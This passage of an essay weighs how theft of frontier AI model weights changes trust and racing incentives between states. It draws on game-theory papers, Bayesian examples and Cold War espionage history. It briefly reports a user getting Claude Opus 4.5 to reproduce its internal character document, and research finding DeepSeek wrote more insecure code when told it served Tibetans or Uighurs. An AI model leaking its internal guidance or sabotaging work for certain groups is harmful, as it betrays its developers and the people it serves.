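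Stealing weights differs from learning a rival's capability in other ways, because it also closes part of the gap. The model has a simple formula for the extreme case in which the slightest lead decides the race and both sides know where they stand: the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe. If the rival steals a model that halves the gap to 0.45, and the owner finds out, the leader's safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster goes from zero to 50%. A spy who had only photographed the owner's test results would have left the gap at 0.9. (The paper leaves espionage to future research, so this is an application of its formula to a case it doesn't analyse.)

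The reassuring half of the argument also assumes that a state which sees it is far behind will take fewer risks, but people in a laboratory may take more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

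The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data afterwards, they found that seeing the opponent play unsafe nearly doubled a player's odds of doing so in the next round. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but this result is only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113), so I wouldn't put much weight on it. If governments also take more risks when they are behind, a thief that tests a stolen model and finds it a year ahead of its own might become less careful than before.

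Regular information about a rival may be more useful than a single look, because it makes agreements easier to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the better of their two AIs gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means going no faster than safety research.

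Each firm sees the other's new model only when it is deployed, so a firm that starts racing in secret builds up a lead during the delay. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the racing firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before the other can respond. When the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is low enough, pacing fails at any delay, and when it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay. Spies with continuing access to a company's servers could do some of the same work. Fudenberg and Koh's model concerns profit-seeking firms, but they think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

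Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), distinguishes transparency from trust, which it defines as each firm's belief that the other is rational, not that it is benign. When trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium of the model. Theft can give a state a better view of what its rival is doing, but it is hard to see how it could increase trust.

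Testing the stolen model can still change what the thief does. In the racing example, a rival needed 50% confidence to hold back, and fear of permanent domination raised that to about 92%. Suppose a rival is 60% confident and races because it fears domination. It steals the owner's best model, finds it much less impressive than rumoured, and decides that falling behind would be bearable. Its 60% confidence is now enough for it to hold back, although its opinion of the owner has not changed.

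### Finding a model that the owner had kept secret

A thief might steal a model that nobody outside the owner's country knew existed. The thief then learns that the owner had something it could have offered and didn't. With the earlier figures, the absence of an offer lowers the thief's belief that the owner is benign from 40% to about 27%. If the model had been public, the thief would have made that adjustment before the theft.

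However, complete surprise is unlikely, because everyone in the field knows that AI companies have unreleased models. Suppose the rival already thought there was an even chance of a secret model, whatever the owner's type. Then the absence of an offer was weak evidence even before the theft, because there might have been nothing to offer. It had lowered the rival's belief from 40% to about 34%, and finding the model lowers it further to 27%.

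Benign owners also have reasons to keep a model to themselves. A government worried about what a model like Mythos could do in cyber operations would be unlikely to send it to a rival. If the probability that a benign owner would offer such a model is 0.15 instead of the earlier 0.5, finding out about the model lowers the thief's belief that the owner is benign only from 40% to 39%.

Older technologies show the same mixture of motives. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and several more by 1990, before dismantling them. Neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb, and it feared isolation or retaliation if anyone found out. A state would have hidden the programme for those reasons whether or not it had aggressive plans. States may also advertise a capability to deter others, as the Americans and Soviets did with their hydrogen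 bomb tests.

Concealment is much stronger evidence of the owner's intentions if the owner had promised not to do what it concealed. Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit how capable their models could be, and that a benign government would secretly break the agreement with probability 0.1 and a hostile one with probability 0.5. A thief that initially thought the United States was 40% likely to be benign should lower that to about 12% if it stole an American model over the limit, and raise it to about 55% if it stole the best American model and found it within the limit.

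This is probably the most that stolen weights could reveal about intentions, and it works because the two types of owner would choose differently. Finding one model over the limit proves that somebody broke the agreement, though perhaps a company did so without its government's knowledge. Finding a permitted model proves little unless the thief is sure the owner doesn't have another that is over the limit.

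### What does weak security suggest?

Somebody chooses how well to guard the weights, so a successful theft can be evidence about the owner's intentions. Suppose theft succeeds with probability 0.4 against a benign owner and 0.2 against a hostile one. A successful theft then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the thief's belief that the owner is benign from 40% to about 57%. If the two probabilities were reversed, a successful theft would lower that belief from 40% to 25%.

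Weak security could be a good or a bad sign about the victim's intentions. It is a good sign if states that mean to dominate others with AI guard their models more closely, as they should, because they have more to lose if others get a copy. But a benign government should worry that a stolen model will reach terrorists or set off a race, while a reckless one may neglect security because security measures slow its engineers down, which would make weak security a bad sign.

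Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can get into an American superintelligence project, rivals may keep pace with it, but if spies can't, the project may provoke a military attack. An owner that understood this might leave its security a little loose, either because it was benign and didn't want to frighten anyone or because it was hostile and didn't want to be attacked before it was ready.

There seems to be no study of whether aggressive states guard technical secrets better than peaceful ones, so a rival has little basis for deciding whether easy theft suggests peaceful or aggressive intentions. A Cold War example hints that ease of theft reflects a society's openness instead. Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, links the Eastern bloc's success in penetrating West Germany's defence ministry, and NATO through it, to the West being a largely open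 society. Someone who thinks open societies are less aggressive could treat easy theft as a sign of peaceful intentions, but the Soviet leadership would probably have rejected that premise.

A rival that takes a successful theft as a good sign must take a failed one as a bad sign. In the version where success raises the belief to 57%, failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.8 and lowers it to 33%. An official who thinks that weak security shows contempt for the dangers of AI and that strong security shows a plan for domination is being inconsistent, because either finding would make the official more suspicious.

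American companies, not the American government, make most of the decisions about how model weights are protected. Lohn told a congressional commission that few laws covered the subject. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require incident reports, but their rules on cyber defence are abstract. He suggested that the federal government could set specific requirements for the largest developers, as it has for pipelines and railways. He also described the companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business often depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology. Inexperience and the need for wide access can explain a company's weak security without any reference to foreign policy.

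A rival can allow for this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government determined how well the weights were guarded and an 80% chance that a company did. In the first case, the figures of 0.4 and 0.2 apply. In the second, theft succeeds with probability 0.3 against either type. The overall probabilities are then 0.32 and 0.28, so a successful theft raises the rival's belief from 40% to about 43%, a small change even if the rival knows which way to adjust. The level of security would be better evidence if the government took over guarding frontier models, because the choice would then be its own.

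The rival may not need to steal weights to learn how secure the leading American developers are. Published assessments already rate their security, and a state that has been probing their networks for years has presumably judged it for itself.

### Values and refusals inside the model

The weights of a modern language model also contain traces of what its developers wanted it to do. They trained it to refuse some requests, to take a certain tone, and to favour some values over others. Nobody can read these preferences directly from billions of numbers, but a thief can look for them by questioning the model.

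In November 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce a document of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and priorities Anthropic wanted it to have. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained the model on it. Weiss needed only ordinary paid access. A thief with the weights could presumably do the same more thoroughly and without the owner noticing.

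In the document, Anthropic wrote that one of the most catastrophic outcomes would be a group of people, possibly including its own staff, using AI to seize power illegitimately. A Chinese analyst who found that passage in a stolen model could reasonably take it as some evidence about Anthropic. The company hadn't published the text and had used it to shape a product it sells, which makes it stronger evidence than a press release. But Askell said that Anthropic intended to release it, and a later version came out in January 2026, so the analyst would have learned slightly early what the company was willing to make public.

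The passage is much weaker evidence about the American government, which didn't write it. A government that planned to dominate its rivals could let a company sell a well-behaved model to the public and arrange something different for itself. The model's refusals wouldn't stop the government either, since the owner can remove them as easily as a thief can.

A version made for the government might be more revealing. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when working with classified material. If China stole one, it would learn something about the work those agencies wanted done. But a peaceful state also has intelligence analysts and war planners, who would want a model that didn't refuse to read their files. To learn about intentions, the thief would have to find that the model had been trained for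 a task only a hostile state would want done, and it isn't obvious what that task would be. Training to attack a Chinese power grid wouldn't be enough, because a state that only wanted to deter an attack might make the same preparations.

A model's contents are probably more closely linked to the state's aims in China, where the government regulates what developers' models may say, but even there the contents can be ambiguous. Lohn cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote code with more security flaws when told that it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. This could be deliberate sabotage, or an accidental result of training the model to treat those groups as a sensitive subject, which might make it respond poorly to any request that mentions them. The two explanations have very different implications for the Chinese government's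 intentions, and having the weights (which DeepSeek publishes) doesn't by itself settle which is right.

### Stolen plans and the war scare of 1983

Some stolen material is about intentions. A war plan sets out what a state would do and when, and planners write it for the officers who would have to carry it out. In Jervis's terms it is an index, unless the owner planted it. Heuser reports that Western officials in the 1980s thought the East gave more weight to top-secret NATO documents passed on by spies than to anything NATO announced in public. They assumed Moscow must know from these documents that NATO did not intend to attack.

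The best-known supplier of such documents was Rainer Rupp, a West German official at NATO headquarters who worked for East German intelligence under the code name Topaz. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were at their worst in years, and some Warsaw Pact forces went on alert. In The Berliner's *The spy who saved the world*, Rupp recalls telling his handlers that, as far as he could see, no attack was planned. According to the magazine, his message reassured the Soviets, who called off an offensive.

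If that were right, it would be a striking case of stolen information reassuring a frightened rival. But while Rupp's access is well supported, the claim about an offensive is not. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, uses Eastern bloc archives and interviews to argue that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was a real attack. East Germany's defence minister briefed his country's leader on the exercise without alarm, and Czechoslovak military intelligence gave it barely more than a page. Several Soviet generals later denied that there had been a scare, and one asked why the interviewer was so interested in this exercise. On this evidence, there was no Soviet attack for Rupp to prevent.

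Other historians, including Heuser, think the fear was more serious, at least among some military leaders. Rupp's own testimony doesn't settle the matter, because he gave it long after the event and his role seems more important if the danger was greater. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) quotes an interview in which he recalled hearing that "the Russians are really scared". In another interview, in 2015, he said the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike. *Able Archer 83 and the Myths of the Second Cold War* mentions a fictional version of the story, the German television series *Deutschland 83*, in which an East German agent stops a Soviet nuclear strike during the exercise.

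East German files show that a state can steal an enemy's war plans, understand them, and still not be reassured. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, spies obtained NATO's actual war plans, including the 1981 plan of the US Army's V Corps. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, recognised in its preface to that plan that the concept was defensive. Yet East German and Soviet leaders went on acting, even among themselves, as if NATO's defensive strategy might be cover for a surprise nuclear attack.

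Bayes' rule shows how this could happen without anyone disbelieving the documents. Suppose a spy has a 0.95 probability of finding a defensive plan in a benign alliance's files and a 0.2 probability of finding one in a hostile alliance's files. Finding one then raises a 40% belief that the alliance is benign to 76%. But a hostile alliance might also keep defensive plans, since it too could be attacked, and store its first-strike plan separately. Someone who puts that second probability at 0.8 should end up at only 44%. Heuser also notes more mundane obstacles. Western counter-intelligence didn't know everything that had leaked, and documents may have arrived in fragments, or with an interpretation from the spy or the analysts that no Westerner would have expected.

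Soviet officers had another source of reassurance besides plans. General Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff said they listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's system for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles thinks much of their confidence came from this. They could remain suspicious of NATO's intentions and still be fairly sure it wasn't attacking that day. A stolen copy of an AI model can't provide that kind of warning, because it shows what the model could do when the thief copied it, not how the owner is using it now. Hackers who stayed inside the developer's network might see more. As Banerjee observes, an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets too, and its internal messages would be a better place than the weights to look for anyone's intentions.

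## How does a theft deepen suspicion and provoke countermeasures?

A victim that discovers the theft learns something about the thief's intentions, even though the thief may learn little about the victim's. The thief chose to break into another country's computers or bribe its engineers, and the victim can ask what sort of rival would do that.

A frightened rival might steal the weights almost as readily as an aggressive one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victim thought there was a 55% chance that its rival was benign. It assumes that a benign rival with the opportunity would steal the weights with probability 0.6, for fear of what their owner might do with them, and a hostile one with probability 0.9. The theft then has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 and lowers the victim's belief that its rival is benign to about 45%. This modest drop crosses the 50% threshold from the first version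 of the racing example, so a victim that would have held back before the theft now races.

A theft is stronger evidence of hostility if it breaks a promise. If the two governments had agreed not to steal each other's models, and a benign rival would break the agreement with probability 0.1 and a hostile one with probability 0.5, the victim's belief that its rival is benign should fall from 55% to about 20%.

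Even if the theft doesn't change the victim's opinion of the thief, the victim now has to plan for a rival with a much better model.

A theft can't deepen suspicion or provoke countermeasures until the victim finds out, which can take years. American officials knew by early 1944 that secrets were leaking from the atomic bomb project, but not how many or which. The historian Michael Gordin told the Carnegie Council (2010) that codebreakers began to read the relevant Soviet telegrams only in 1949.

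### Locking up the next model

A state whose model weights are stolen can guard its next model more closely, deny the thief things it used to get openly (as American measures against Chinese AI firms aim to do), or retaliate. How strongly it retaliates depends partly on what kind of act it takes the theft to be. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for domination, and they sketch an escalation ladder for such attacks. The lowest rung is spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings. Weight theft is on the next rung, alongside covert attacks that spoil training runs or make chips fail. Open cyberattacks on data centres come next, followed by physical attacks on them.

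A thief who regards copying a file as ordinary spying could be surprised when the victim treats it as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tell each other in advance how seriously they regard different hostile acts, so that nobody misreads an attack. Without such an understanding, each side will judge the severity of an act by its own standards.

The victim also has reason to fear sabotage, since an intruder who can copy the weights may be able to alter them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. This unpredictability would also make it easy for a nervous victim to blame the thief for failures that had ordinary causes.

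A victim that responds to theft with very tight security makes another theft harder, but such security has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman mention cutting a project's computers off from outside networks and keeping staff under intense surveillance, which might put off some of the best researchers. Such measures probably also mean concentrating the work in a few places, which makes an air strike more tempting because a single attack could destroy more of it.

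### What the thief makes of the new secrecy

Almost any state, benign or hostile, would tighten its security after its best model was stolen, so the thief should not treat the tighter security as evidence of the victim's intentions.

Before the theft, the thief might have followed the owner's work through published research, conversations between scientists, and its own spies. Some of that could have shown that the owner was putting its computing power into medicine or safety research. Once the owner hides everything in response to the theft, the thief can see less, so a thief that was 40% confident of the owner's good intentions is unlikely to become more confident.

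Secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. A state that has just lost its best model to spies will presumably want to show inspectors less than it would have before.

Physical protection raises the same problem and is more alarming. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They think even rumours of such fortifications could make rivals fear that the owner was about to try for a monopoly, and they suggest formal understandings not to build them. A rival that sees the construction can't tell whether the owner wants to protect an ordinary project from saboteurs or finish a decisive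 one without interruption.

Many people in the thief's own government may not know about the theft. Gordin describes the shock among Soviet physicists in the late 1980s when they learned how much of their atomic bomb had come from spies. They had assumed that American talk of espionage was propaganda. An official who doesn't know about the theft sees the victim's countermeasures as unprovoked and its explanation for them as a lie.

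Meanwhile the stolen copy becomes outdated. Suppose the owner produces a new generation of models every six months, and the thief, which has fewer chips, every twelve. If the thief was three generations behind before the theft and level just after it, it then falls behind by one generation a year and is three behind again after three years. An agreement to share weights might have given it a right to the next version too, whereas the theft gives the owner a reason to protect that version better.

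The thief can work this out on the day of the theft, so it may see the next year or two as the best position it will ever have. That is a dangerous belief for a frightened government. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before they lose the chance. A theft might postpone that moment, but the thief would still expect to fall behind.

### Seventeen months or five

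A theft could frighten both sides at once, as the earlier example shows. In that example, the theft of a model that can automate 90% of AI research cuts the owner's margin from 17 months to five. The example and its numbers are hypothetical.

The owner's eight months consist of two four-month rounds of training. The thief has fewer chips and needs 20 months for each round, so it would finish in 40. Without the theft, it would first have spent about 18 months building a similar model, and would have finished in about 58. The owner would finish far ahead either way, so the theft barely matters.

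However, neither side knows these figures. The owner thinks that a round might take the thief anywhere from five to 80 months, and it plans for the five. (Strictly, the five months cover only one of the thief's two rounds. Counting both gives 10 months with the theft and 22 without it, but the theft still costs the owner 12.)

If the owner had 17 months, it could give half its computing power to safety research. Its own two rounds would take 16 months instead of eight, and it would still expect to finish first. With five months, or even 10, an owner that plans for the worst couldn't spare that computing power.

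The thief has the owner's best model but still fears that it is about to lose, because it thinks one of the owner's rounds might take as little as a month. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its computing power on safety.

The example depends heavily on the owner planning for the worst case. An owner that trusted the central estimate of 40 months would have no reason to hurry. The example also assumes that weights matter a great deal compared with chips, which is open to dispute. And if theft can calm a race, as some people argue, it might calm the thief even as it alarms the owner.

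In another hypothetical scenario, the countermeasures do the damage. For commercial reasons, a company develops a model that makes AI research ten times faster, but it guards the model badly and China steals it at once. The American government then secures the company so that later models are safe from theft. But the stolen model has sped up Chinese research too, so the United States races to build AI much smarter than people in order to stay ahead. The new security is too late to preserve the American lead, but it does hide what the United States does next. If the company had been secured before the theft, the United States would have had a longer lead and could have used some of it to go slowly.

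One reply is that a company with poor security would have to stop work while it installed something better, which would slow the race. Such a pause seems unlikely if the government thinks it has only months to spare. Another reply is that it may never be possible to stop a determined state from stealing a model that thousands of people use. The thefts would then continue, and the thief wouldn't fall behind in the way described above.

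### What Moscow had already taken

There is no public case of weight theft to test this sequence against. The closest well-documented case is the theft of atomic bomb secrets. In 1944 and 1945, British and American officials argued about whether to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, but Soviet spies had already stolen much of the information.

The historian David Holloway gives the chronology in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In October 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, passed on a British report concluding that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Late in 1944 the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He told the Soviets that plutonium would not work in the simplest design, which fires one piece of material into another, and described the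 design that did work, which squeezes the plutonium inwards. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, reported the same problem. Gordin puts the most relevant stolen material at about 1,000 pages. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

The Soviet leadership did not entirely trust what it had stolen. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police and later the bomb project, suspected that some of the British material was too good to be true and might be a trap. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency to speed up their programme even when the United States was about to test its first bomb. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

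Several years of stolen secrets produced only a fairly small Soviet atomic bomb project. Stalin turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

### The case for telling Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it. As Holloway explains it, the two leaders would have told Stalin that they were building a bomb, that they knew he was working on one too, and that all three countries needed to discuss how to handle it after the war. Bohr hoped that governments would see the bomb as a common threat and cooperate to control it.

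Some British officials also tried to interest Washington in post-war control during 1944, but Churchill rebuffed them, according to *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023). That September he and Roosevelt agreed to continue atomic collaboration between their two countries. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser, was alarmed that the president had settled this without American technical advice. In the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that Roosevelt had only partly thought the matter through.

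Bohr's proposal to tell Stalin that the project existed comes unusually close to a pure test of whether a gift of information differs from a theft. Stalin would have learned almost nothing new except that his allies were willing to tell him.

Truman had a chance to tell Stalin about the bomb at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, and a committee advising him on the bomb had come to recommend it. Truman said only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force, and witnesses disagree about whether Stalin replied at all. Three Soviet memoirs record Stalin saying afterwards that the Soviet project would have to speed up, or that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement.

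Holloway thinks telling Stalin more fully what he already knew might have reduced some of the bomb's "poisonous legacy" in US-Soviet relations. But he no longer shares Bohr's larger hope, which he held when he began his book on the subject. Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. If Truman had announced the weapon and then declined to give details, Stalin would probably have taken it as a threat.

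### Stimson's memorandum

Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, gave Truman a paper at Potsdam that advised going slowly on disclosure and looking for ways to use the American head start to make the Soviet Union freer. Within two months, on 11 September, he told the president that this wouldn't work. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he predicted "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" unless the United States invited the Soviets into a partnership. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if Americans went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

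Stimson proposed that the United States consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly. The United States might offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also lock up the bombs it had, provided that all three agreed never to use one without the others' consent. They could share later discoveries about atomic power for commercial or humanitarian purposes. Theft cannot give a state this kind of claim to the owner's later discoveries.

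Stimson admitted that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner as a result, but he thought the risk worth taking. Kydd's theory recommends this kind of gesture, which a state bent on domination would be much less willing to make. The sacrifice was the promise to stop making bombs, since only the United States had any to give up, and not the sharing of information. Patterson pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had not proposed revealing how to make the weapon.

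The cabinet discussed the subject on 21 September, and the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) preserves brief notes. Stimson said the United States had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away." Six of those present agreed with him, and a seventh, Julius Krug, agreed but wanted to wait six months. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, objected that the United States might give everything and receive nothing, and Tom Clark, the attorney general, wanted to keep carrying a big stick. Truman said he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial.

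John Snyder wanted more study, but thought an offer might be a way to find out how far other nations would cooperate. The United States could learn about Soviet intentions from the response.

Nobody in the notes mentions Soviet spies. Much of the argument was about whether to give away something that Fuchs had already handed over.

Truman did not take up Stimson's plan as it stood. On 8 October he said the United States would not tell other countries how to make atomic bombs. Two days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Secretary of State James Byrnes said a decent peace had to come before any international discussion of the bomb. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

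### How did Soviet leaders read the secrecy?

The best evidence comes from later memoirs and a few internal records, so we know what Stalin did more clearly than why. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin and his colleagues basically saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. They expected Washington to use the bomb for political pressure, and they were partly right, since Byrnes hoped to do so.

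Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the two priorities of Soviet policy were to build a bomb as fast as possible and to stop the United States from gaining any diplomatic advantage from its own. Stalin pursued the second by refusing to look frightened. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He expected another great war in 20 or 30 years and wanted to be ready for it, but he didn't expect an American attack soon.

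Stalin already had this attitude when Stimson wrote his memorandum, and the crash programme had started three weeks earlier. The memorandum's failure could therefore only have confirmed them, not caused them.

Moscow followed the American debate closely. A secret digest from the news agency TASS (1945) reported on the dispute between Americans who wanted to keep the "secret" and those who wanted international control. Another TASS digest carried Truman's statement of 8 October. The statement was evidence that the American government had considered sharing the methods and decided against it, which nothing in Fuchs's papers showed. It is not known whether Stalin distinguished between these two kinds of evidence.

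Spies also reported on American efforts to hold the Soviet programme back. Soviet intelligence knew that American forces had taken 1,000 tons of uranium oxide out of a part of Germany about to pass to the Soviets, and that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had ordered the bombing of a uranium plant north of Berlin. The Soviets could learn something about the American attitude towards them from these actions, whereas knowing how the bomb worked told them little about what the Americans intended to do with it.

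Another cause of suspicion was joint atomic work with Britain and Canada. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, had warned Truman in a memorandum how badly Moscow might take it, according to the summary in NonproArchive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In November 1945 the three governments declared that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic power and called for a United Nations commission. Brown notes that they would meanwhile keep exchanging scientific information among themselves. According to Holloway, Washington and Moscow had no substantive discussion about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946.

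### The spies become news

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with a bundle of files. They led investigators to Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who confessed to passing on atomic secrets. The public heard about the spy ring in February 1946.

The files contained only hints of what Soviet intelligence had been doing. But The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Started the Cold War* endorses the historian Amy Knight's argument that the defection ended widespread complacency about the Soviets. *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, goes further. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, Truman was at first willing to consider cooperating with Stalin, but then found that it would be political suicide, especially after the public learned about the spies.

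Soviet spying had given Moscow its information years earlier, but Truman suffered politically for it in 1946, when voters found out. Even if a president privately thought that any frightened state would spy, he would still have had to answer to people who took the spying as proof of bad faith.

That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act. It stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. The spy scandal probably made it easier to pass a strict law, but it was not the only reason for shutting Britain out. Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers had initialled a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) shows that by the following May the three governments were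 already disputing what those words meant. Roitto (2015) finds that the Americans were reluctant to continue the cooperation and seem to have used the bomb to strengthen their position against the British too. If the Americans wanted to keep their atomic advantage over an ally, they are unlikely to have shared it with Stalin even if there had been no spies.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the news broke early in February. Later that month, Senator Joseph McCarthy gave his speech about communists in the State Department. According to Gordin, people then argued that Fuchs had given the Soviets the bomb, that this had made the world less stable, and that spies had infiltrated the government at every level.

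Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme in late January, just before the public heard of Fuchs's confession, so public reaction to the confession did not prompt it. Scientists had debated such a bomb since 1942. Gordin thinks the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 gave supporters, such as the physicist Edward Teller, a powerful new argument for what they already wanted. The theft therefore contributed to the decision mainly by helping the Soviets test an atomic bomb sooner.

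Opposition to sharing secrets with Britain also came before the confession. *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* describes members of Congress publicly attacking the idea in July 1949, and Acheson assuring them that there would be no exchange of weapon information without their full knowledge. Fuchs was a British subject, so his case must have helped the opponents of sharing, but it did not create the policy.

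### What would have happened without the spies?

The Soviets would have got the bomb anyway. Stimson's experts thought it would take them four to 20 years without American help. It took them four with stolen information. Gordin thinks they would not have needed much longer with public information alone, partly because the US government had published an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. Soviet officials translated it and distributed it widely, while Beria let very few people see the stolen papers.

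Spies also could not supply uranium, which was what the Soviets lacked most. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in some way, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Stolen designs saved time on physics, but the Soviets could not have used them without uranium.

The United States and the Soviet Union might not have agreed to control the bomb even if nobody had stolen anything. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled uranium mining and other dangerous activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One explanation that doesn't involve spies, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

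Craig and Radchenko seem to think the bomb itself mattered most. Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, a review of their book, reports their argument that neither country could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat. If so, each would have had to be more than 99% sure of the other before agreeing to disarm. A government that was 40% sure at first would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 150 to reach that threshold, whereas the offer of weights in the earlier example had a ratio of 5. With a threshold that high, any trust that Gouzenko's files destroyed would already have been far too low for disarmament.

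The spy scandals still did harm. They narrowed what an American president could offer, and agreements short of full disarmament might have needed less trust. But both sides were strongly suspicious of each other before either scandal. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* points out that wartime secrecy about the bomb project was directed at the Soviet Union as well as Germany from the beginning.

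### How stolen weights differ from atomic secrets

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can be useful even where it breaks down. It breaks down in several ways here, and these differences don't all support the same conclusion.

After Fuchs stole instructions for an atomic bomb, the Soviets still needed reactors, uranium and four years of work to build one. Stolen weights are a finished product, so a state that has the chips could run the model almost at once, and the victim would have much less time to respond. Unlike an atomic bomb, a stolen model can also help to develop its successor.

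On the other hand, a bomb of the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, and the Soviets had learned to make more by building one. Stolen weights become outdated faster, and the thief learns less from them, so fear of falling behind again should be stronger after a weight theft than it was in Moscow after 1949.

The United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test by filtering dust from the air over the North Pacific. A real victim would have no comparable way to detect what a thief was doing with a stolen model in the thief's own data centres, so the victim would have to guess, like the owner in the hypothetical example.

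Atomic secrecy was also government policy, so Stalin could reasonably treat it as evidence about the government. A company that restricts access to its models after a theft may just be protecting its revenue.

The biggest difference may be what the victim expects. The Soviet Union and the United States had just won a war as allies, and many Americans took Soviet spying as a betrayal. American and Chinese officials already assume that the other side is trying to steal from them. If a benign rival would steal a frontier model with probability 0.95 and a hostile one with probability 0.99, then a victim that was 55% confident its rival was benign should still be 54% confident after discovering a theft. Voters who hadn't thought about such spying until the news broke could react much more strongly, as they did in 1946.

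## When can a victim's muted response count as a signal?

A government might discover that a rival has copied its best model and then say nothing in public, impose no sanctions and expel no diplomats. The thief could take this as a sign that the victim is not hostile, since a hostile state might have retaliated. Unlike the theft, the response was the victim's choice, so it can be evidence of the victim's intentions.

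Unfortunately for the thief, states keep quiet for many reasons, and most of them have nothing to do with goodwill.

### Why victims keep quiet

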